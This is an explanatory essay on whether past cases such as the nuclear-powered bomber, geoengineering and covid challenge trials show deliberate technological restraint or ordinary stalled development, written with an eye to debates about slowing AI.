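# Why technological restraint is easier to see in retrospect than to achieve in advance

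## What counts as technological restraint

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a workable and wanted technology, or to do so more slowly, because of its risks or ethics. Historians study it to explain why some inventions never arrived, and arms control scholars study it because many treaties are meant to achieve it. More recently, people debating whether anyone could slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have searched history for precedents. The record is hard to interpret because the absence of a technology looks the same whether people held it back or could not make it work.

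### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The American nuclear-powered bomber left such a gap. The Air Force began paying for studies of it in 1946. A bomber that could stay up for days without refuelling would be safe from a Soviet first strike on its base, and for a while the idea seemed within reach. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted B-36 bomber made 47 flights with a one-megawatt reactor in its bomb bay, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025). The flights tested the shielding that would protect a crew, and the reactor did not power the aircraft. In 1958 General Electric ran jet engines on nuclear heat continuously for 64 hours on a ground test stand. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. By then the government had spent about $1.04 billion over 15 years, according to a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which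 audits federal spending for Congress. Nobody had built a prototype or flown an aircraft on nuclear power.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists the atomic aircraft among abandoned technologies and attributes its abandonment to cost and concern about risk. Documents support both reasons.

The case for risk rests mostly on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for the reactor. In 1952 the AEC agreed to let the Air Force test the aircraft at its remote reactor station in Idaho, and the Air Force spent about $780,000 on plans and designs for a base there. In December 1958 the commissioners voted unanimously to bar flight tests from Idaho and every other AEC site. The agency's general manager later told GAO that the potential risks of a crash "more than outweighed" the money already spent. According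 to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, test flights would have to start from an island or the coast and stay over the ocean. By the end of the decade, the possibility of a reactor crashing had alarmed the public as well as officials.

Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, gave reasons of money and prospects. He wrote that a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote" and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. The paragraph doesn't mention radiation or crashes, but that alone is weak evidence because a budget message would be expected to give budget reasons. The same list of savings also includes deep cuts to the B-70, a supersonic bomber, because missiles would do the job for less. The B-70 ran on ordinary fuel, so fear of scattering fission products over a city doesn't explain those cuts. Its inclusion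 suggests that missiles and money were the reasons for cutting both bombers, though the comparison is imperfect because Kennedy kept the B-70 going as a small prototype programme.

### Three conditions

A case must meet three conditions to count as restraint. The technology was workable, so people could have built it at the time. It was wanted, so someone had reason to build it. And someone withheld it because of its risks or ethics. A technology that was both workable and wanted is called viable. If any condition fails, the case is probably a stall, a slowdown that technical difficulty, cost, weak demand or poor management would have caused even without a decision to withhold the technology.

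The bomber is hard to judge on all of them, including workability. In May 1959 the AEC's scientific advisers concluded that reactor technology was good enough to fly an experimental aircraft, and in June they added that militarily useful performance looked likely. In July Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, wrote that the programme was still at least four years away from something that could "just barely fly", and that no dependable military use was possible before about 1970. (Smithsonian magazine credits the "barely fly" remark to the auditors, but GAO was quoting York, who was then arguing against an early flight.) Much of this disagreement depends on what the aircraft had to do. An aircraft that could take off on nuclear heat was probably feasible, but it is much less clear whether a bomber worth having was.

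Demand was just as uncertain. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Defense Department that the aircraft had considerable military potential, but that they could not state a military requirement for it. The contractors did want it, and Time's *Grounded by the Budget* records protests from airframe, engine and electronics manufacturers when Kennedy cancelled the work. But a manufacturer's desire for a contract is a poor substitute for customer demand. If any enthusiast counts as the "someone" who had reason to build, almost every failed project meets the condition, so it is useful only if that someone could pay for the product or order it.

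Judged by motive, the AEC's vote on test sites clearly counts as restraint, but Kennedy's cancellation, on its face, does not. The project's changing objectives are another possible explanation, one that has little to do with how Kennedy or the AEC saw the danger. GAO counted eight successive sets of objectives between 1952 and 1961, from flight demonstration to weapon system to pure research and partway back again, and doubted that any project so complex could reach its goal when its objectives kept changing.

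The verdict depends on why the bomber was never built. The case is restraint if York was wrong and a useful bomber was only a few years away, the Air Force would still have wanted it once it had missiles, and the AEC's refusal is what stopped it. If York was right, the case is a stall, because the AEC's refusal barred flights that no worthwhile aircraft was going to make. It is also a stall if the bomber would have worked but the Air Force no longer wanted it once it had missiles, or if the Air Force still wanted it but eight changes of plan ended the project.

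The conditions also overlap more than they appear to in a list. Stephen Schwartz, who led a Brookings Institution study of what US nuclear weapons cost, told Smithsonian magazine that the basic problem was that the shielding needed to keep the reactor from killing the crew made the aircraft too heavy. That is an engineering failure, but it depends on a judgement about how much radiation a crew may receive. Some supporters of the programme saw this and proposed crewing the bomber with older aviators, who would probably die of other causes before the radiation killed them. A government willing to do that could have had a lighter aircraft.

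One reasonable approach is to treat operators' safety as part of a machine's specification, since a bomber that kills its crew is of little use to an air force, and to count it as restraint when risks lead someone to give up an otherwise useful machine. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a research group's collection of case studies, uses a stricter definition, limited to cases where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up over harms that would not directly affect that actor. That includes concern for people under the flight path but not for the Air Force's own pilots. The three-condition definition is wider because it also includes a government that gives up a weapon for fear of what an accident would do to itself.

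### Development, deployment and delay

People can restrain a technology's development by not building it or by building it more slowly. They can restrain its deployment by building it but not using it, or by limiting its use. The AEC's 1958 vote was narrower than either. It restricted where anyone could test the aircraft but not work on the engines and reactors, which continued for more than two years. In 1960 the Air Force still expected to prepare a prototype on the ground in the new Idaho hangar before hauling it to a coastal base.

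Kennedy's cancellation went further, but it was also partial. He ended development of the powerplant and the airframe but kept the research on high-temperature materials and high-performance reactors, for which the AEC budgeted about $19.9 million in the 1962 fiscal year. Anyone who says a country "gave up" a technology should specify which of these activities stopped. A country can reverse its decision in weeks if it has a finished weapon in storage, but it needs years if it never finished the engine, though fewer if its laboratories have kept working on the materials.

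Delay also differs from permanent abandonment. Maas's essay describes restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, and in a later comment on his survey of about 160 candidate cases, he distinguishes restraint from delay and from abandonment after development. The definition at the start of this section is looser and includes going more slowly. The reason is practical, since a historian can report that a technology has not come back yet but cannot know that it never will.

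Nuclear-powered flight has since returned in a different machine, the missile. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War, then shelved them as too hazardous. In October 2025, according to its own generals, Russia flew one, the Burevestnik cruise missile, for 14,000 kilometres over 15 hours. An explosion in 2019 that killed seven people reportedly involved the same weapon. TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* (2026) reports that President Putin said in May 2026 that work on the missile was in its final stage. In August, two aircraft that track missile tests arrived at an Arctic airfield, which might mean another launch, according to an analyst cited in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl”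 Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

A missile has no crew, so the shielding problem that stopped the bomber mostly disappears. The demand is also newer. TASS, a Russian state agency, dates the start of the project to after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, when Russia wanted a weapon that could fly around them. Workability and demand therefore depend on the time and the buyer, and a verdict of restraint or stall that was right for the United States in 1961 need not hold for Russia sixty years later.

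### The counterfactual

The claim that restraint stopped the nuclear bomber depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the restraint. Nobody can observe that outcome. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010), an essay on methods for inferring causes, treats this as a missing-data problem that follows from the definition of a causal effect. An effect is the difference between two outcomes, and only one of them occurs in any single case. Researchers have to estimate the other, usually from cases that are similar in most respects but had no restraint.

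There are a few such cases for the bomber. In the same decade, the US Navy launched a nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus* (1954), whose crew lived close to the reactor. A submarine can carry heavy shielding far more easily than an aircraft can, so the contrast suggests that weight mattered more than a general dread of reactors. Soviet engineers also flew a reactor in a modified bomber and concluded that nuclear aircraft were impractical, although public alarm had much less influence on weapons policy there. This is evidence against the idea that American public opinion was decisive, but it would be stronger if the two programmes had been independent. A false report in 1958 that the Soviets were already testing a nuclear bomber helped keep the American programme funded, and each side's loss of interest presumably weakened the other's reasons to continue.

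How firm the estimate is depends on what we suppose had been different. Without the AEC's vote, but with all else the same, the programme would probably still have ended in 1961. The vote may have delayed it (military officials had warned in 1957 that moving the test base would probably put back the first flight), but no aircraft was ready to fly, and Kennedy would have had the same missiles on order. On that narrow question, the case looks like a stall that included a real act of restraint. If nobody in the 1950s had worried much about radiation, the amount of shielding, the choice of engine and the location of the tests might all have been different, so an estimate for that world is little better than a guess.

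### Two claims about restraint

Arguments about restraint often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The retrospective claim is that restraint caused a past slowdown. The prospective claim is that an actor who wants a slowdown can bring one about. The first concerns the causes of a known effect and the second concerns the effects of a chosen cause, a distinction that *Causality and Statistical Learning* traces to John Stuart Mill in 1843. Historians mostly look for the causes of known effects, but someone who wants to slow AI, or to find out whether anyone could, needs to know what a given action would do.

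Establishing the retrospective claim does not establish the prospective one. If new papers proved that Kennedy cancelled the bomber because he feared a crash over an American city, they would strongly support the retrospective claim. But a government or campaigner hoping to stop some other technology would still not know whether they could create that kind of fear on purpose, or whether it would be enough. Kennedy cancelled the bomber in the same message in which he asked for ten more missile submarines and a doubling of production capacity for Minuteman missiles, so he gave up little military strength. He also spoke for the government, which was the only customer. An actor with no substitute to offer and no influence over the buyers could share all of Kennedy's fears and still fail to stop a technology.

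One success shows that restraint is possible under some conditions, but not how many similar efforts failed. The failures are easy to overlook because the technologies went ahead. It is more useful to ask, as AI Impacts does of its cases, under what circumstances ethical concerns or risks to other people can outweigh large incentives. An answer would help an actor who could tell in advance which circumstances applied.

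If the nuclear bomber was a stall rather than a case of restraint, people who believe in restraint lose a precedent. But that would not show that a working bomber would have been impossible for a determined government to stop, because no government had to try in 1961.

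## The view that restraint is common and undercounted

Some researchers think that people slow or turn down valuable technologies far more often than histories of invention suggest. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) presents a strong version of this view. Grace was responding to people who worry about AI but think slowing it is futile because they assume that any technology with enough funding will be developed. She replied that the world "barely pursues any technologies".

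### Weak economic pressure

Most possible machines go unbuilt because nobody would gain from them. Grace puts some kinds of advanced AI in this group. If builders knew that a system would probably ruin them, they would have no economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake.

More contentiously, she lists about ten fields that she guesses have substantial economic value and have progressed drastically more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. In medicine, she writes, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also includes fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population), new recreational drugs, nuclear power and human cloning.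 She adds several kinds of weapon but says they may just not be useful.

Grace also gives the example of penicillin, which was delayed without anyone trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If small obstacles could hold up something that valuable for eleven years, Grace reasons, economic forces must be "feebler than commonly thought", and people who choose to resist them have a better chance of succeeding than they think.

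Grace also thinks coordination requires less than people assume. Even people who find Victorian dress more attractive than modern clothes almost never wear it in the street, though no treaty forbids it. Stigma and habit might similarly keep people from pursuing a line of research. In a later post, she asks whether people who say technology can't be slowed believe that funding, costs and regulation have no effect on its pace, and whether they also think it can't be sped up. She suggests that people may not think of the drug industry as slowed down because they are used to how it works.

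The penicillin example raises a problem for Grace's own list. If valuable technologies often stall with nobody opposing them, then the absence of a technology that people did oppose is weaker evidence that the opposition stopped it. Weak economic pressure makes restraint easier, but it also makes stalls more common, and Grace's guesses about value and motive don't distinguish restraint from a stall.

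### Technologies that leave faint records

Maas's collection of about 160 candidate cases is much larger, though it isn't independent support, because Grace drew partly on his spreadsheet. The collection covers delays as well as abandonments. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

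In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that even a list this long may undercount restraint. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but mostly forget weapons that were proposed and never built. Some decisions to hold back left no public record, and some technologies are so completely absent that historians have no reason to suspect anyone considered them. Even when a record survives, people often misread the motive, assuming that the government knew the technology could never work and would otherwise have rushed to build it.

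The point about records is a good one, but it also applies to technologies that stalled for other reasons. A bad idea that a manager dropped after a month leaves even less behind than a weapon that ministers debated. Sparse records therefore suggest that more technologies went unbuilt than anyone has listed, but they don't show what share people held back on purpose. Maas says that many of the candidates on his list need much further analysis, and he finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". The flying shuttle and the sawmill don't count as restraint, since nobody withheld them over risks or ethics. Overall, Maas makes the fairly modest claim that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict, and often better than people expected at the time.

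### Geoengineering

Neither list measures how strong the incentives were. AI Impacts tried to do that by putting values on geoengineering, human challenge trials and nuclear power, three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names eleven other plausible cases, including airships and fracking, that the group has not investigated.

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger examines a form of geoengineering called stratospheric aerosol injection, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. He estimates a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year and a global benefit of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, 100 to 10,000 times the cost. The benefit is the projected damage from climate change, assuming the particles would prevent most of it. Side effects, mainly lower solar power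 output and perhaps slower crop growth, would cost about $100 billion a year or less.

The sums look different for any single actor. Heninger infers that geoengineering would be worth something like $10 billion a year to some large countries, since they spend tens of billions of dollars a year on climate policy and expect net gains of tens of billions more. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. He concludes that oil companies would gain little, if anything, judging by what they already spend to protect their market: tens of millions of dollars a year on climate denial and, for some, a few billion on green investment.

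Opponents resisted geoengineering at three stages: publication, outdoor experiments and deployment. Blocking each stage helped block the next. Until 2006 a taboo limited scientific journals to one or two papers on the subject a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than 50 a year. Heninger found two attempts at outdoor experiments since 2010, neither of which went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the technology, so the reports that guide government funders did not recommend experiments, and little funding followed. When someone did propose a test, environmental groups, sometimes with indigenous groups, persuaded advisory committees and governments to stop it. Heninger thinks large countries won't attempt deployment without experiments to measure the risks.

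His colleague Rick Korzekwa, in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, notes that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the technology to be safe, which nobody can do while opponents block even small experiments. But Korzekwa isn't surprised that no country has deployed the technology. The particles would act within months or years and warming has not yet done very much damage, so a government loses little by waiting. The lack of research is therefore better evidence of restraint than the lack of deployment.

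The block on research was never complete, and it has weakened considerably since Heninger wrote. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* lists two small outdoor releases since 2008, in Russia and the UK, and planned university experiments in the UK and Sweden that ended after local opposition. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, global research funding totalled about $340 million between 2007 and 2025, half of it public. The British funding agency ARIA now plans to support five small outdoor experiments. Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign group that opposes the technology, lists 2025 awards totalling about €127 million (roughly $150 million), including €62 million from ARIA and €50 million for Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up. Those awards equal more than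 two-fifths of POST's nineteen-year total, though the two counts may not cover the same grants.

Another company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons of sulphur dioxide without waiting for the research. It has released 213 by its own count, and Mexico responded with a ban. The quantities are tiny, about 0.1 tonnes by spring 2025 according to US regulators cited in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026). The same article reports that the European Union is offering €35 million for research on detecting such interventions, partly because a government or company might act without international agreement. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from the technology.

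The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) records that many US state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor SRM research and use. But more than 250 people attended a climate intervention summit in Reykjavik in October 2026. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) connects the new openness to intervention with growing pessimism about limiting warming by other means. Interest rose as the need became more pressing, which suggests that some of the earlier inactivity came from weak demand.

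It is also unclear whether sunlight reflection meets the condition of being workable. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that, six decades after the first papers, nobody knows whether the world could ever use it responsibly. She blames the lack of a shared plan among teams and funders, who each pursue their own questions. If she is right, opposition only partly explains the slow progress.

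### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a candidate vaccine and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary phase 3 trial, the large test before approval, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some to catch the disease. The phase 3 trials of the Pfizer and Moderna covid vaccines took four months, and a challenge trial can take two. A group called 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries willing to take part in covid challenge trials. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

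Heninger's study for AI Impacts (2023) estimates the effect of that delay under two scenarios. In the cautious one, researchers finish their preparations by July 2020, when the phase 3 trials began, and save two months. In the aggressive one, they skip the preparations in March 2020, expose volunteers directly to people with covid, and learn which vaccines work by May, six months earlier than they actually did.

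To value those months, he used an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the pandemic caused $10–22 trillion in losses and 1.1–1.4 million deaths in the United States. He spread these totals evenly over 25 months, so two months account for 8% and six months for 24%. To check the deaths, he compared the year before vaccines became widespread (540,000 deaths) with the year after (430,000), a difference of roughly 10,000 a month.

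| Estimated US savings | Two months earlier | Six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $0.8–1.8 trillion | $2.4–5.3 trillion |
| Lives, from the monthly average | 90,000–110,000 | 260,000–340,000 |
| Lives, from the before-and-after comparison | 20,000 | 60,000 |

He multiplied the money by four and the deaths by six to get worldwide estimates of trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives. He thinks both methods probably underestimate, the first because vaccines arrived just after the worst of the pandemic, and the second because people took fewer precautions in the second year and new variants appeared.

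The number of months is the weakest part of the calculation. Before a challenge trial, researchers have to produce the virus to medical standards and find a dose that causes only mild illness. AI Impacts says this usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, and eight at the fastest. To be ready by July 2020, researchers would have had to start in November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. If they had started in January 2020 and worked at the fastest pace, they would have had results around November, when the ordinary trials produced theirs. The two-month gain therefore requires either faster preparation than any Heninger describes or much groundwork before the pandemic. Heninger himself calls the six-month figure very speculative. He found no detailed plan for such a trial, factories might not have been ready to make the vaccine, and the public might have trusted it less.

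Heninger attributes the caution mainly to institutional review boards (IRBs), the ethics committees that approve medical research in the United States. Congress created them in 1974 after a series of scandals, including hepatitis experiments on mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School. A board doesn't have to justify its decisions, and researchers can't appeal them. Scientists get the credit for a great discovery, but the board shares the blame if a trial harms someone, so it has good reason to delay or refuse trials. It also faces no consequences if a vaccine arrives late. Korzekwa adds that social norms reinforce the boards' caution. He suspects that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA and medical ethics, it might not have survived as a company.

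This explains why boards would be cautious, but Heninger names no board that turned down a covid challenge trial in 2020, so it is hard to say how much of the delay boards caused. The restraint was also only partial, because people slowed one emergency use of an established method without giving the method up. Korzekwa counts at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes them as standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria, dengue and yellow fever.

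### Pauses of fifty years

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger responds to writers who think that only a global police state could stop AI for long. He argues that ordinary institutions have already paused several technologies for about 50 years while the rest of the economy kept growing. His main example is American nuclear power, and his others are geoengineering, challenge trials, human genetic engineering, and the use of nuclear explosives in construction.

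Heninger disputes the usual objection that research would move to a country with looser rules. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which depend on skilled people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. Such clusters are hard to build, so when regulation destroys one, it typically doesn't reappear abroad. Copying is much easier, because the designs and skills already exist and everyone can see the benefits. A government therefore has a better chance of preventing an invention than of stopping its spread. He points out that about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by his count only two developed them independently. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. He attributes this to the best medical research still being in the West.

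As a counterexample, he notes that the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. The Soviet state had its own laboratories and a strong military motive, and it didn't need to attract investors or foreign talent, so the argument about clusters probably applies better to commercial technologies than to secret weapons programmes.

The 50-year figure also needs care. AI Impacts dates the restraint on challenge trials from the 1974 law, and the restraint on geoengineering from either 1974, when someone proposed it, or 2006, when the taboo broke. Heninger was writing in 2023, so "about 50 years" is largely the time since the 1970s. Pauses still in effect may last much longer, but a few cases that began in the same decade can't show how long a typical pause lasts. Counting geoengineering as a 50-year pause also assumes that someone had a strong reason to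 deploy it in the 1970s, when the benefits in his estimate were still decades away. Heninger himself says there is much less evidence for thousand-year pauses, and that effective bans take a concerted effort.

### Who could have captured the value

The main weakness of the AI Impacts cases is that a technology could greatly benefit the world without strongly tempting anyone in particular. Korzekwa concedes that it is unclear who could have captured the value, and so whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. By Heninger's own figures, a large country would gain at most a hundredth of what the world would gain from geoengineering. A country that declines to pay for a benefit that mostly goes to others may be acting out of self-interest rather than restraint.

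The two researchers disagree about vaccines. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars in extra profit by launching a vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa doubts it, because demand wasn't changing that quickly and a company that launched later would still have sold its doses.

Korzekwa answers his own doubt by arguing that some institutions exist to pursue public benefits. Governments subsidise solar panels and pay for research on obesity, so they presumably had some reason to want an earlier vaccine or a cooler planet, even if no company could profit. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much governments wanted either one, and Heninger's figure of $10 billion a year for a large country is already an attempt to measure that.

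The objection matters less for the geoengineering experiments. A small outdoor test needs a grant and some equipment, and scientists can want to run one without expecting large profits. They had designed these tests and meant to run them, but opponents stopped the work over risks and ethics, so these are fairly clear cases of restraint. However, only a few research teams with modest budgets gave something up, so we can learn much less from them about a company or government that expects to keep most of the gains.

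## The view that most apparent restraint is stalled development

Technologies often stop improving, or never arrive, without anyone trying to stop them. If this is what usually happens, restraint may not be needed to explain many of the cases that Grace, Maas and AI Impacts collected, even where people opposed the technology. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Heninger, who also wrote the case studies of restraint.

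### Plateaus in performance

In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger gathered 11 series of performance data, such as the longest bridge span, the efficiency of steam power plants and the land speed record. He found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years and ranged from 5 to 53. Overall, these technologies spent roughly 45% of the time on plateaus.

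The most dramatic plateau is in the intensity of artificial light. The record did not rise for 17 years after 1943. Then the laser arrived, and over the next 16 years the record rose by a factor of ten billion. After 1976 it did not rise again for 19 years. One of Heninger's proposed causes fits this pattern well. He takes it from Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book supplied some of the data. Engineers work within a basic design, which Sahal calls a technological guidepost, and make many small improvements until they have the best version of it. Progress then stops until someone finds a new basic design.

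The record for the highest altitude a person has reached probably stalled for other reasons. It did not rise for 16 years after 1935, a period that included the Second World War, when research priorities changed sharply. It then rose until 1970, during the Apollo programme, and stood for at least the next 53 years. Beating it would have taken another trip to the Moon or beyond, and no government flew one for half a century after Apollo ended.

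Heninger's other proposed causes are physical limits, limits on the size of the system that uses the technology, changes in prices (cheap fuel gives people less reason to improve a tractor's efficiency), and regulation. He doesn't say which cause produced which plateau, so restraint could explain some of them. It is unlikely to explain most of them, since people had little reason to campaign against brighter lasers or longer bridges.

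The averages are rough. Heninger looked for visible changes in the data and did no statistical analysis. Two of the 18 plateaus, both in the energy of particle accelerators, are only slowdowns. At least three were still going when the data ended, so their full length is unknown. The series come from Sahal's book and from an earlier AI Impacts search for sudden jumps in progress, so they are not a random sample. A search for jumps will tend to find technologies that stand still between them.

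Whether a technology appears to have stalled also depends on what is measured. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) tracked broad functions, such as storing energy, over a century or more. They found continual improvement and no clear levelling off, even as lithium batteries overtook lead-acid ones. Such broad measures can hide a plateau in one device when another takes over its job. But arguments about restraint usually concern a particular technology, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, so Heninger's narrower measures suit them better. Three of his plateaus, in altitude, bridge spans and the height of structures, lasted 45 years or more. The length of a 50-year pause, like those he attributes to regulation and social norms, therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone imposed it.

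### Forecasts that failed

Many claims about restraint concern technologies that never arrived. For these, a list of expected technologies written in advance is a better guide than a record of performance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which included 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked a panel to score them and published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

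The panel's eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% met this standard. Kahn and Wiener had expected far more to come true. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser reads that as a probability between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought each of the main 100 was more than 83% likely.

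About 80% of the computing and communication forecasts were correct, while in every other field, half or fewer were. The panel's favourites included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business. Its four worst were human hibernation for months, human hibernation for days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, effective defences against ballistic missiles.

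Forecasts of hibernation probably failed because nobody could make it work, but other forecasts failed for lack of demand. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, wrote that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but "we don't want them". He thought someone in 1966 who projected recent progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the large exception, and he suspected it had misled people about the pace of change in other fields.

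About 55% of the technologies that two well-known forecasters confidently expected within 33 years did not arrive in time. At that rough base rate, about 160 of 290 expected technologies would be missing, as many as Maas has on his list, even if opposition had never made any difference. Maas didn't build his list that way, and many of his candidates were never widely expected, but the calculation shows that a technology's absence alone is weak evidence of restraint.

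The 55% figure comes from one book of overconfident forecasts, so more cautious forecasters might have had fewer failures. Some of the technologies were late and may still come. The figure also includes any failures that restraint caused. One of the panel's four worst forecasts was the use of nuclear explosives in construction, which Heninger counts among his 50-year pauses. The rate of failure without restraint must therefore be somewhat lower than 55%, though nobody has gone through the list to find out how much.

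### Badly managed bomb programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are one of the larger groups on Maas's list, since states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 they started or considered. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans offers another reason for some of these failures. He examined 17 projects in which leaders had decided to build a bomb, not just explore the idea. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years.

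One would expect the opposite if technical difficulty were the main obstacle, because by then the science was no longer secret and most of the later states already had research reactors. The averages depend on very few cases, and the three late successes include South Africa, which took only five years, and North Korea, which took 29. The change in the success rate is harder to dismiss. If a project's starting date made no difference, the chance of all seven early projects being among the ten successes would be about 1 in 160. Hymans admits that every list of such projects is unreliable, but says the other lists show the same trend.

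Hymans attributes the slowdown in bomb projects to poor management. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to do meticulous work, and they do it best when they control that work themselves. A leader who wants to overrule them meets resistance in states with strong institutions, but not in states built around one ruler, where scientists learn to please their superiors. A ruler who badly wants the bomb is likely to interfere more. Most of the early projects were in states with strong institutions, and most of the later ones were in states built around one ruler. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) argues that neither money nor international controls explain the slowdown as well as management does, because the states that failed were richer per person at the start than those that succeeded, and the controls were weak until the early 1990s.

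Iraq is Hymans's main example. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the country's scientists enthusiastically took up Saddam Hussein's order to build a bomb. After nearly a decade and about $1 billion, they had produced tiny quantities of enriched uranium and none of the highly enriched uranium a bomb needs. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, an interview for The Diplomat (Keck, 2012), Hymans said the scientists had split into warring factions that cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it. China, by contrast, tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its target. The general in charge had protected his experts from Mao's politics. China's nuclear submarine project lacked that protection, and the Cultural Revolution wrecked it.

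Gaurav Kampani questions this account of Iraq in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a set of reviews of the book. He points out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and that they still achieved little. Kampani blames the project's chief scientist, who rejected a proven design for a key part of the enrichment process and kept his teams from talking to one another. He also asks why the same state succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, says the case studies show that management matters, but not how much it matters compared with other causes. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies but don't settle every outcome, and that political control became suffocating only once Saddam's son-in-law took over.

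Kampani's objections are serious for a theory of dictatorship but matter less here. Iraq wanted a bomb and had made little progress towards one by the 1991 Gulf War, whether Saddam or his chief scientist was at fault. Its effort had stalled, so it is a mistake to count Iraq as a state that gave up the bomb out of caution.

The argument covers only part of Maas's group. Six of the 17 dedicated projects ended in abandonment, so most of the abandoned programmes on his list must be ones that states only explored. Hymans attributes the abstention of states that never committed themselves to weak demand instead. He argues that the bomb's effects are so large and indiscriminate that it is useless for almost every military purpose, and that most leaders think building one is more trouble than it's worth. If so, these states abstained out of ordinary self-interest. But the bomb's indiscriminate killing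 also makes it repugnant, and a government that declines to build one may not know which was its reason.

One of the failed projects also involved something close to restraint. According to Hymans, Yugoslavia's scientists were reluctant to work on President Tito's bomb because exposure would have ruined their reputations and cut them off from colleagues abroad. Kampani, summarising Hymans's book, writes that so much scientific talent had also moved abroad by 1974, when Tito ordered the bomb, that the country no longer had the people to build one.

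### The early electric car

Even when a technology plainly stalled, people can disagree about why. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s but soon declined, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on Maas's survey, objected that the masculinity explanation relies on too many steps and too weak an effect, and suggested that batteries had failed to keep up with petrol engines. Neither explanation would make this a case of restraint, but the cultural one suggests that people could delay a technology by changing the culture.

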